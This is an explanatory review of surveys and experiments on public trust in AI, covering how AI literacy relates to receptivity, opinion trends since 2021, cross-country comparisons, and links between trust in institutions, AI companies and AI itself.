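*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. Of 301 people surveyed online, 64% predicted the opposite, that people who understand how AI works would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

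Most of the researchers' own tests found the opposite. They measured AI literacy with multiple-choice questions, which test what people know about AI rather than what they think they know. Among 234 undergraduates, those with lower scores were more willing to have a chatbot help with written assignments or write them outright. Among 401 people online, lower scorers reported having used AI tools more often in the previous six months. In a nationally representative sample of 1,006 Americans, lower scorers had a stronger preference for AI over a human for tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. The effect was modest, with a score one standard deviation lower associated with a preference for AI a little under half a point stronger on a seven-point scale.

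Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a joke without having a sense of humour may find the feat magical and feel some awe, which makes the program more appealing. Knowing about training data and pattern matching makes the feat seem less magical. In the sample of 1,006 Americans, lower scorers were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry".

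This explanation implies that the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. To test this, the researchers had an AI model generate pairs of tasks, each pair from the same line of work, and drew up a set of ten from its output. In news reporting, for example, one task was writing an opinionated editorial and the other was checking facts and sources. People with lower literacy were again more receptive to AI for tasks like the editorial, but people with higher literacy were more receptive to it for tasks like fact-checking.

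Tully and colleagues define receptivity as a person's proclivity towards using AI, which is closer to reliance than to trust. In a further sample of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy were slightly more receptive even though they thought AI less capable and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. In a separate test, lower scorers also considered the use of AI less ethical. They therefore had less performance trust and probably less moral trust, yet they were keener to use the technology, so their greater receptivity is not evidence that people trust AI more when they know less about it.

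One of the researchers' measures, a general index of receptivity, includes a statement about trust: "I trust companies using artificial intelligence as much as I trust other companies." They used the index for the sample of 1,000 and for a comparison of 27 countries based on polling from late 2021. Countries with less AI expertise scored higher on the index and on each of its statements, including the one about trust. But that statement concerns companies rather than AI systems, and a pattern across countries may not hold among people within a country. Among the 1,000 individuals, a literacy score one standard deviation lower was associated with a score only about 0.09 points higher on the seven-point index.

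Low AI literacy is also different from being bad at technology. Stone's press release for the journal, *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers*, describes the receptive group as less tech-savvy. Yet among the 401 people who reported their past use of AI, those who were readier to adopt new technology in general had used AI tools more. People who scored lower on the AI literacy test were somewhat less ready to adopt new technology (r = 0.27), but they reported using AI tools more, even after the researchers controlled for this readiness and for general knowledge.

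Tully and colleagues measured what people knew about AI but did not teach them anything, so the studies can't show that AI lessons would make people less receptive to it. If lessons did have that effect, people might also come away thinking AI is more capable. For example, someone who had taken a course on how chatbots work might be more willing to let one check a tax return but less eager to let it write a eulogy.

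## Opinion polls since 2021: has trust fallen as AI improved?

If people trust AI less as it becomes more capable and humanlike, opinion polls should show trust falling over the past several years of rapid progress. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) give the share who were more concerned than excited.

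| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Among all adults, concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. AI improved greatly in the three years after 2023, and many more people started using it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, although Pew reworded the question in between. If each advance in capability reduced trust in AI, concern should have kept rising over this period.

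The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when AI began to seem more capable and more human to many people. Vanneste and Puranam's theory could explain the jump, but so could several others, because news coverage of AI and predictions of lost jobs increased at about the same time. The starting point is also a little uncertain. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) notes that Pew's 2021 question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as an example. People who were thinking of dictation programs may have worried less.

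### Young adults

The average is flat because two large changes nearly cancel out. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Gallup, another polling organisation, reports a similar rise among adults under 30 in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

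Every age group had the same AI systems, so improvements in AI can't by themselves explain why one group became more worried and another less. Heavier use might explain the difference, if people who use chatbots a lot come to distrust them. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% compared with 28%). But between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by only 4 points among people aged 30 to 49, compared with 16 points among those under 30.

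### Questions about trust itself

Someone can be concerned about AI without distrusting it, and some polls ask about trust more directly. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how much of the time they could trust AI-generated information, a question about performance trust. The National AI Opinion Monitor asks whether people have confidence in AI to act in the public interest, which is closer to moral trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes the monitor's latest results.

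| Poll | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
| Rutgers | Confident in AI to act in the public interest | About 46% (late 2024) | 46% (summer 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |

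Trust barely changed on either measure, while expectations of harm rose by 8 to 11 points. People apparently came to expect more harm from AI without finding its answers much less reliable. Much of the change in Quinnipiac's figures may have come from undecided people forming an opinion. The share who gave no opinion about harm fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell less, from 38% to 34%.

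Gallup also found that the share of respondents who thought AI would do worse than people at particular tasks fell between 2023 and 2026, by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. The public therefore noticed some of the improvement, but almost the same share thought AI did more harm than good in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%), despite the dip in between.

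Wording explains much of the difference between polls taken at about the same time. Roser compared five surveys that all used probability samples, in which people are chosen at random instead of signing themselves up. Gallup offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, and only 9% said it did more good. Quinnipiac didn't offer that answer, and 34% of its respondents expected more good than harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

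Wording explains the different trends less well. Pew's question could miss deepening worry, because people who are already more concerned than excited give the same answer if they become more worried. That might be why Pew found so little change between 2025 and 2026. But it doesn't explain why Gallup's figure for harm fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 while Pew's figure for concern stayed level. Nor does the option of a middle answer, since both questions offer one. People may have begun to think better of AI's effects on society without feeling any happier about having it in their lives.

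The steady 46% in the National AI Opinion Monitor also hides opposite shifts by party. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both groups were judging the same improvements in AI, so politics is a likelier explanation than anything the systems did.

The Monitor did not draw its sample at random, although the researchers weighted the results to match the population. Polls that anyone can join can be badly wrong. Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's randomly recruited panel. But Pew's panel gives some support to the Monitor's findings on the parties. In 2026, 56% of the panel's Democrats and 49% of its Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

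### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes polling by the research company Ipsos in about 30 countries. The share of people who said AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose slightly, to 52%. Between 2022 and 2025, belief in the benefits rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, so opinion did not worsen everywhere after chatbots arrived. However, Ipsos asks about products and services, and people may see the benefits of a translation app more easily than those of "AI" in general.

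The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed people in 17 countries shortly before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and again in 2024. People had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it, even as more of them used it. This is the clearest evidence that trust itself has fallen. But the two surveys span the same period as the jump in Pew's series, so they can't show whether trust kept falling as AI improved or fell once, when chatbots arrived.

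Across countries, by contrast, trust tends to be higher where people use AI more. In the later Melbourne and KPMG survey, as Stanford HAI reports, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, and trust there was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it. This doesn't show that trust rises within a country as use grows. The online samples over-represented educated people in cities in some emerging economies, although the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

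### From search engine to friend

None of these polls measured how humanlike people find AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From tools to thieves*, the closest yet to a test of the paradox in the general population. Between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few gaps, they asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". The nearly 12,000 usable answers included a calculator, a fairy godmother and an uncle who is right half the time.

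The researchers used a language model to estimate how well "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI" in each metaphor, compared with "it". The score was log [P(he or she) ÷ P(it)], where P is the estimated probability of each pronoun, and a metaphor counted as humanlike if its score was above zero. For example, "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike because "he is a teacher" is more likely than "it is a teacher". The researchers scored warmth and competence by measuring how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words for qualities such as kindness or skill, and for their opposites.

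In relative terms, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the period and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine. The fall in competence is odd because AI was improving quickly. The change in metaphors may explain it, since people tend to describe a search engine by what it can do and a friend by what the friendship is like.

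Participants also rated whether AI would be accurate, have a positive effect on most people and be safe to use, and the researchers combined these ratings into a measure of trust. Trust rose by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale between the first month and the last, once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and use of AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing AI as more human made people trust it less. People who chose humanlike metaphors trusted AI slightly more than others did. Warmth and competence predicted trust about five times as strongly as humanlikeness.

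The 57 people who compared AI to a thief, typically because it copies other people's work or takes their jobs, had much lower trust, scoring about 0.6 points lower. A thief is humanlike, competent and not on your side, so this small group's distrust is the closest to the kind Vanneste and Puranam describe. But they seem to have felt robbed by AI in general rather than betrayed by a system they depended on.

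The results are evidence against the paradox, but they are not conclusive. Someone who compares AI to a teacher may not see much agency in it. Two-thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and fewer than 3% in any month were 65 or older. Women and non-white participants chose more humanlike metaphors, and both groups made up a larger share of the sample in the last month than in the first, so part of the rise in humanlikeness may reflect who took part. Because different people answered each month, the study can't show whether anyone's trust changed as AI came to seem more human to them. It also ended before expectations of harm rose in 2025 and 2026.

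### Using AI without trusting it

People have taken up AI quickly even where trust in it is low. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans in February 2026, 63% had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all. These groups must overlap, so at least a fifth of Americans had used AI despite having little or no trust in it.

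Kreps, George and their colleagues had found a related pattern in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, with Americans supporting AI technologies more than they trusted them. Their survey experiment, which Dolan (2023) describes in *The “trust paradox” of AI*, presented 1,008 Americans with AI technologies for armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. They varied several features of each technology at once to estimate how much each affected support and trust. The gap between support and trust was widest for police surveillance and narrowest for social media moderation.

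People with little trust in a technology could still support it because they thought it was effective, believed in the safeguards, expected later versions to be more trustworthy or feared missing out. They also liked systems in which humans and machines could both make decisions more than either fully autonomous systems or full human control. This fits the idea that people are wary of machines that choose for themselves, but they were not simply trying to keep machines out of decisions.

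Supporting police surveillance is different from using a chatbot, partly because people may expect the police to watch somebody else, but some of the same reasons probably apply to both. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. The most common use was searching for information, where people can often check an answer or live with a wrong one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, about half of Americans thought they could trust AI's information "only some of the time", which may be enough for tasks like finding a recipe.

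Nearly a third of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI. Worry about AI was almost as common among people who used it every day (48%) as among Americans overall (50%). Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Rising use therefore shows that people find AI worth using for many tasks, but not how much power they would willingly give it.

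### Jobs, privacy and the news

People may have become more negative about AI because of what they expect it to do to the economy. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans in 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac found a larger increase in a single year, from 56% to 70%. In Pew's data, concern about AI rose most in the age groups where this expectation also rose most.

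| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | No change |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

Four age groups are too few to prove much, and something else, such as the news that young people see online, could have increased both their fear of job losses and their concern about AI. Fear for jobs also cannot explain everything, because people aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to expect job losses but much less concerned about AI. Still, it is one of the few explanations that fit the sharp rise in concern among young people, who are just starting their careers.

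Fear for jobs is also different from distrust. An accountant who thinks AI will replace accountants presumably expects it to be good at accounting. Progress in AI could therefore raise both performance trust and concern, without anyone feeling that a chatbot might betray them. Moral trust might still fall if the accountant concluded that AI companies did not care what happened to accountants.

Privacy worries are widespread, but there is less evidence that they have grown. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 71% of adults thought that greater use of AI would make their personal information less secure, but a single survey can't show a change over time. Research!America (2026), a group that promotes medical research, has repeatedly asked people to choose between two statements about AI. Between 2020 and 2026, the share who agreed that AI has tremendous potential to improve life fell from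 about 52% to 43%, while the share who agreed that it presents significant risks rose from about 33% to 49%. The second statement mentions job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse together, so the results can't show which of them changed people's minds.

Some objections to AI have little to do with the products. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. Someone who resents a data centre's effect on their electricity bill might tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good without having chatbots in mind. Low confidence in companies and the government could lead people to give the same answer.

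### After the warnings of September 2026

Public warnings about rogue AI agents drew new attention to the dangers of AI in September 2026, but a poll taken soon afterwards found little change in Americans' expectations of harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for comparison.

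Other polls disagree about the direction of change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes growing worry, based on a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that views of AI improved in the month to early October, with the favourable share of Americans rising from 42% to 46% and the unfavourable share falling from 51% to 45%. One month's change may be mostly noise, but it gives little reason to think that opinion has collapsed.

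Opinion on the speed of AI progress seems to have changed little. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Pew found 63% on a similar question in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The differences between pollsters are larger than any change attributable to the warnings.

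Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post between 9 and 13 October. According to WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a syndicated ABC News report, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. That looks much worse than Navigator's even split a few days earlier. But when Ipsos asked people about AI's effect on them personally, 50% said it was good and 49% said it was bad. Some of Navigator's respondents may have been thinking of their own lives when they rated AI favourably.

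In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The pollsters didn't ask whether news of particular incidents had prompted these fears. None of these autumn polls covers November or December, when slower effects might have appeared.

Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Just over half (52%) said humans and 33% said AI agents, even though rogue agents were in the news.

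## Surveys and experiments on trust in institutions and trust in AI

Americans in Quinnipiac's autumn poll worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, so their trust in AI may depend partly on who controls it. Surveys that compare individuals mostly support the spillover hypothesis, because people who trust institutions tend to think better of AI. Most of the support for the substitution hypothesis, that distrust of institutions pushes people towards AI, comes from a comparison of countries and a poll that compared chatbots with politicians. Few of these studies can show that one kind of trust causes the other.

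### Differences between people and changes within a person

A survey that questions people once can show only whether those who trust their government also like AI. If researchers return to the same people, they can see whether someone's view of AI changes when their trust in government does. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries over three waves. They used a type of model that keeps the two comparisons apart. In simplified form, it is:

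attitude to AI = constant + B × (the person's average trust) + W × (trust in this wave − the person's average trust)

Suppose a woman's trust in the European Union (EU) averages 8 out of 10 and her neighbour's averages 4. B measures how much better she thinks of AI than her neighbour does for each point of difference in their trust. If a scandal then lowers her trust to 6, W measures how much her view of AI falls with it.

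Koivula and colleagues report a strong link when they compare people with each other. Those with higher political trust over the whole period had more positive attitudes to AI and fewer negative ones, especially if they trusted the EU. This fits the idea that people judge a technology partly by the institutions that supervise it, since the EU writes much of the AI law that applies in its member states.

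But the woman may also be richer, better educated or more trusting by temperament than her neighbour, and any of these could make her think well of both the EU and AI. These differences change little from one wave to the next, so a large W would be better evidence that trust in the EU itself matters. Even then, a single event could have changed her opinion of both.

### What people expect of a government that uses AI

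The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked people in 2025 about six outcomes that government agencies might achieve with AI, such as cutting costs and treating people fairly. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 35% were confident about none of them and 22% about five or six. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic.

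The OECD then calculated how many more of the six outcomes people expected if they thought well of their government in a particular respect. The calculation held constant their trust in the national government, their other opinions of it, and their knowledge of AI, country and demographics.

| Opinion of the government | Extra outcomes expected, out of six |
|---|---|
| It would regulate new technologies appropriately | 0.75 |
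| It balances the interests of different generations | 0.40 |
| The country will reduce its greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
| It cooperates with businesses, unions and others on long-term issues | 0.38 |
| It uses personal data only for legitimate purposes | 0.25 |

Faith in regulation mattered most and was associated with expecting 0.75 more outcomes. Knowledge of AI mattered about as much. People who felt able to explain AI to others expected 0.74 more outcomes than those who didn't know what it was. The calculation controlled for general trust in the government, so a trusting temperament can't easily explain the whole 0.75. But the survey question about regulating new technologies gave AI as its example, so people who already liked the idea of government AI may have answered both that question and the one about outcomes favourably.

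The result for greenhouse gases is harder to explain as a judgment about AI. The OECD suggests that people form a general opinion of whether their government can handle long-term or fast-moving problems. Some respondents may also be generally optimistic.

Older people's doubts about AI seem to have little to do with their trust in government. They trust their national government slightly more than younger people do, yet the share of people who expected none of the six outcomes was 24% among adults under 30 and 41% among those aged 50 and over.

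### What predicts trust in AI across 47 countries

The Melbourne and KPMG survey *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 48,340 people in 47 countries to estimate how strongly institutional trust and three other factors predicted trust in AI.

| Factor | What it covers | Weight in predicting trust |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that current laws and safeguards make AI safe, and confidence that organisations will use AI in the public's interest | 0.62 |
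| Benefits | Good results that people expect from AI | 0.23 |
| AI literacy | Knowledge, training and confidence in using AI | 0.11 |
| Risks | Concern about possible harm from AI | −0.08 |

Of the four factors, institutions were by far the strongest predictor of trust, and worry about risks was the weakest. Together, the four explained 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of opinions.

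The figure may be high partly because the questions overlapped. The institutional factor measures whether people trust organisations such as the government or Google to develop and use AI well, and whether they think the law makes AI safe, rather than whether they trust those organisations in general. The measure of trust in AI also included how trustworthy people thought AI systems were. Someone who has just said that current law makes AI safe will probably not then call it untrustworthy.

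Many respondents also can't have known much about the law when they answered questions about it, since 83% were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. People who feel comfortable with AI may assume that somebody must be regulating it, in which case their trust in AI would produce their confidence in institutions. The model treats confidence in institutions as the cause and trust in AI as the effect, but answers collected at one time can fit either direction.

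In the 17 countries the survey covered in both 2022 and 2024, trust in AI fell, but the average rating of whether current laws were adequate stayed the same. A loss of faith in the law therefore can't explain the average fall in trust, although fewer people considered the law adequate in nine of the countries. A loss of confidence in companies and other organisations may still have contributed.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. The most popular assurance was a right to keep their data out of it (86%). Approval by an independent third party was the least popular, though 74% still said it would help. This modestly supports Knowles and Richards, who want outside auditors to reassure the public. But respondents can easily say that a safeguard would reassure them, and they may not notice when a product has one.

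### A general tendency to trust

Some people rate almost everything highly. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,259 people who used some kind of smart technology, from ChatGPT to smartwatches and robot vacuum cleaners. In every country, people who said new technology helped them feel close to others had more trust in AI, the companies that develop it and social media giants. Feeling close to others is not evidence that OpenAI is honest, so a general warmth towards technology may explain all three ratings.

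Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers*, a summary of the same research, emphasises the close relationship between trust in AI and trust in the companies behind it. Spillover would produce such a relationship, but so would a general liking for technology. Cvetkovic and colleagues cite earlier studies that link trust in corporations generally, rather than AI companies, with trust in AI or more positive attitudes to it. Measuring trust in corporations generally avoids asking nearly the same question twice, but the link could still come from a trusting temperament.

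Changes in American politics offer a way around the problem, because people's temperaments don't reverse after an election. A Republican administration replaced a Democratic one in January 2025. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. In the National AI Opinion Monitor, confidence in AI itself also fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans over a similar period.

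This is some of the best evidence for spillover, since confidence in AI moved with confidence in the people in charge. But it comes from two separate surveys, so it doesn't show that the same people changed both opinions. Some respondents may also have used the AI questions to express their view of the president, particularly if they associated AI companies with the new administration.

### Countries where people trust each other less

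The main statistical evidence for substitution comes from comparing countries. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) compared trust in AI, from Gillespie and colleagues' research, with trust in other people, from the World Values Survey. Among the 38 countries with data on both, those where people trusted each other less tended to trust AI more (r = −0.35). The paper concludes that AI can compensate for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy.

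A correlation of this size explains only about 12% of the variation between countries, and national wealth could account for much of the correlation. Many poorer countries have low trust between strangers. People there may have high trust in AI because they expect it to improve their job prospects or give them medical advice they can't otherwise get. They might turn to a chatbot because they can't reach a doctor rather than because they distrust doctors.

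Trust in other people is also different from trust in institutions. In the emerging economies that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 57% of people trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in the emerging economies were also more confident that big technology companies would use AI in the public's interest (84% compared with 64%), and slightly more confident that their governments would (65% compared with 58%). These differences between countries seem to fit the pattern of spillover, in which trust in the organisations that build and run AI carries over to AI itself.

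Even a strong correlation between countries could coexist with the opposite pattern inside each of them, as two invented countries show.

| | Share of people who trust others | Their trust in AI (0–10) | Trust in AI among everyone else | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 5 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Country B | 20% | 7 | 5 | 5.4 |

In both countries, people who trust others rate AI two points higher than people who don't. Country B has fewer trusting people but a higher average rating for AI, because both groups rate AI higher there. A researcher who had only the national averages might conclude that distrustful people rate AI higher than trusting people do, which would be wrong in both countries.

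The OECD found a similar contrast in its own data. Individuals who trusted their government were more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries with high trust were not consistently more hopeful than others. The difference between societies in the 38-country comparison may therefore be real but explain little about why any particular person trusts a chatbot.

International surveys also disagree about where people distrust AI, which adds to the doubt about national averages. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes distrust as almost entirely confined to the English-speaking developed world. But Cvetkovic and colleagues found that people in France, Germany and Poland trusted AI less than people in the United States or Australia did. Their respondents already used smart technology and answered in 2024, so the results may differ because the surveys sampled different groups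 or took place at different times.

People may also be less free to criticise companies and governments in some countries. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which trust in technology companies was about 30 points higher in China than in the United States. The gap was larger for AI companies. Jones connects China's rising trust with its tight control of information and limited free press.

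### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

A second argument for substitution comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs regular online discussions about AI. According to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, which seems to suggest that the public is ready to replace politicians with chatbots.

In CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants responded to a statement that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Someone may agree because politicians seem slow, ill-informed or corrupt, without wanting AI to set taxes. Someone who distrusts both AI and politicians, but politicians slightly more, could also agree. Such statements also tend to attract extra agreement because some people find it easier to agree than to object.

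The sample is another problem. More than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part over seven rounds, and CIP describes them as globally representative. But a typical round had only about 1,000 people, or roughly 14 per country if all 70 countries were equally represented. Participants also gave their opinions through an interface that uses AI, which may have attracted people who were comfortable with AI.

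In CIP's data, 67% of people used AI for emotional support at least once a month. In Gottfried and colleagues' random sample of Americans, only 10% had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Americans may differ from people elsewhere, but the gap is so large that it is risky to treat CIP's participants as typical of the world's population.

The 58% is better evidence that many frequent users of AI have a low opinion of politicians. Family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots. If people were turning to AI out of distrust, we would expect roughly this order, with AI preferred to the sources they trust least. But CIP didn't test whether losing faith in politicians made people more likely to use a chatbot.

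### The product and its maker

CIP also found that 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies, so people's attitudes toward the companies don't fully carry over to their chatbots.

Part of the 21-point gap may come from how the questions were worded. CIP asked whether chatbots would act in people's best interests and whether companies would do what is right. The second question is broader because it also covers how a company treats people other than its users. A company could serve its customers well and still do wrong by its workers, its rivals or the artists whose work it copied.

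The gap disappeared when Cvetkovic and colleagues asked about AI and its makers in the same way. Participants rated their trust in each from 1 ("I do not trust at all") to 7 ("I trust completely").

| | AI in general | Companies developing AI | Social media giants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.03 |
| Japan | 3.81 | 3.93 | 3.45 |
| United States | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.02 |
| Germany | 3.14 | 3.06 | 2.46 |
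| Average of the twelve countries | 3.56 | 3.54 | 3.07 |

Trust in AI and trust in the companies developing it differed by no more than 0.2 points in any country. People trusted social media giants less in every country, even though the researchers gave Google as an example of both kinds of company. People may have been thinking of Google's search engine in one case and YouTube in the other, or the words "social media giants" alone may have put them off.

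The two surveys also asked about different things. CIP's participants rated chatbots, which most of them probably used, while Cvetkovic and colleagues' participants rated "AI in general", which could include facial recognition and military drones. People may therefore trust the chatbots they know and use more than the companies that make them, without trusting AI as a whole more than its makers.

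Vanneste and Puranam predict that attention will shift from the designer to the system. For those chatbots, this shift should raise trust, but it would also leave users vulnerable to the company, which still decides what the chatbot recommends and what happens to their data.

Recent surveys show that Americans have little confidence in AI companies. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Even more, 67%, doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. Chatbot use grew considerably over those two years, so people evidently didn't need more confidence in the companies to use their products. Morning Consult likewise describes AI as one of the least trusted industries it tracks in the United States, even as Americans find more uses for it.

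British opinion is similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in autumn 2026 that three in five people in Britain were not fans of the AI giants. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular. Most people presumably think AI companies make something useful but worry about how the companies behave, which makes it easier for them to regain public support than it would be for a cigarette maker.

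### Competence, motives or power?

A person might distrust an AI company because they think it makes bad products, puts profit before the public, or has more influence than anyone should. Better products would help only with the first complaint. Pollsters rarely ask people to choose between these reasons, but answers to other questions give some clues.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel in late 2025. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, and 44% thought so for service and support, its lowest-rated area. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Doubts about competence are unlikely to be the main reason, given how highly people rated the technology. Anthropic has an interest in the survey's results, though this one does not favor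 the company.

The OECD found a smaller difference of the same kind for governments. About 43% of people were confident that agencies would use AI to tailor services to individual needs, and 42% that agencies would use it to cut costs. Only 35% expected fair treatment, 34% openness about where agencies used AI, and 32% protection of personal information. Some of those doubts could concern competence, because an honest agency can lose data to hackers. But the lower expectations of fairness and openness suggest that people also worry about whose interests the system will serve.

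Power seems to matter as well. Anthropic asked who should decide, and no government scored much higher than the companies. The federal government and international bodies each scored 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%. Yet 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in AI, so many people must lack trust in the government but still want it to oversee the companies, which they trust even less.

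This makes sense if people want the two to restrain each other. When they chose up to three ways to make AI benefit humanity, the most popular was holding companies legally liable for harm (47%). Liability can work even if people distrust a company's intentions, because a selfish company also wants to avoid paying damages. The second choice, putting safety before growth (44%), suggests more directly that people worry about companies' motives.

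Anthropic's heaviest users, who used AI every day both at work and at home, trusted all the institutions more, including AI companies. Good experiences may build trust in the maker, or trusting people may use AI more. But these users wanted government involvement at about the same rate as everyone else (74%), so a company can't assume that customers who like and trust its products will oppose regulation.

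### Experiments that mention AI or change what it does

Experiments can avoid some limits of correlations. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) tested whether using AI changes how people see an institution. They asked Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution to do what is best for society. Some saw only the institution's name, while others read that it used "Artificial Intelligence systems". Each person answered one question, and each version had roughly 700 to 900 respondents.

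| Institution | Trust with no mention of AI | Trust when it uses AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.8 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.4 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.4 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.2 |

Using AI lowered trust in three of the four institutions. Distrust spread from the technology to the institution, which is the reverse of the usual assumption about spillover. Some survey correlations could therefore arise because people who dislike AI think less of the organisations that use it.

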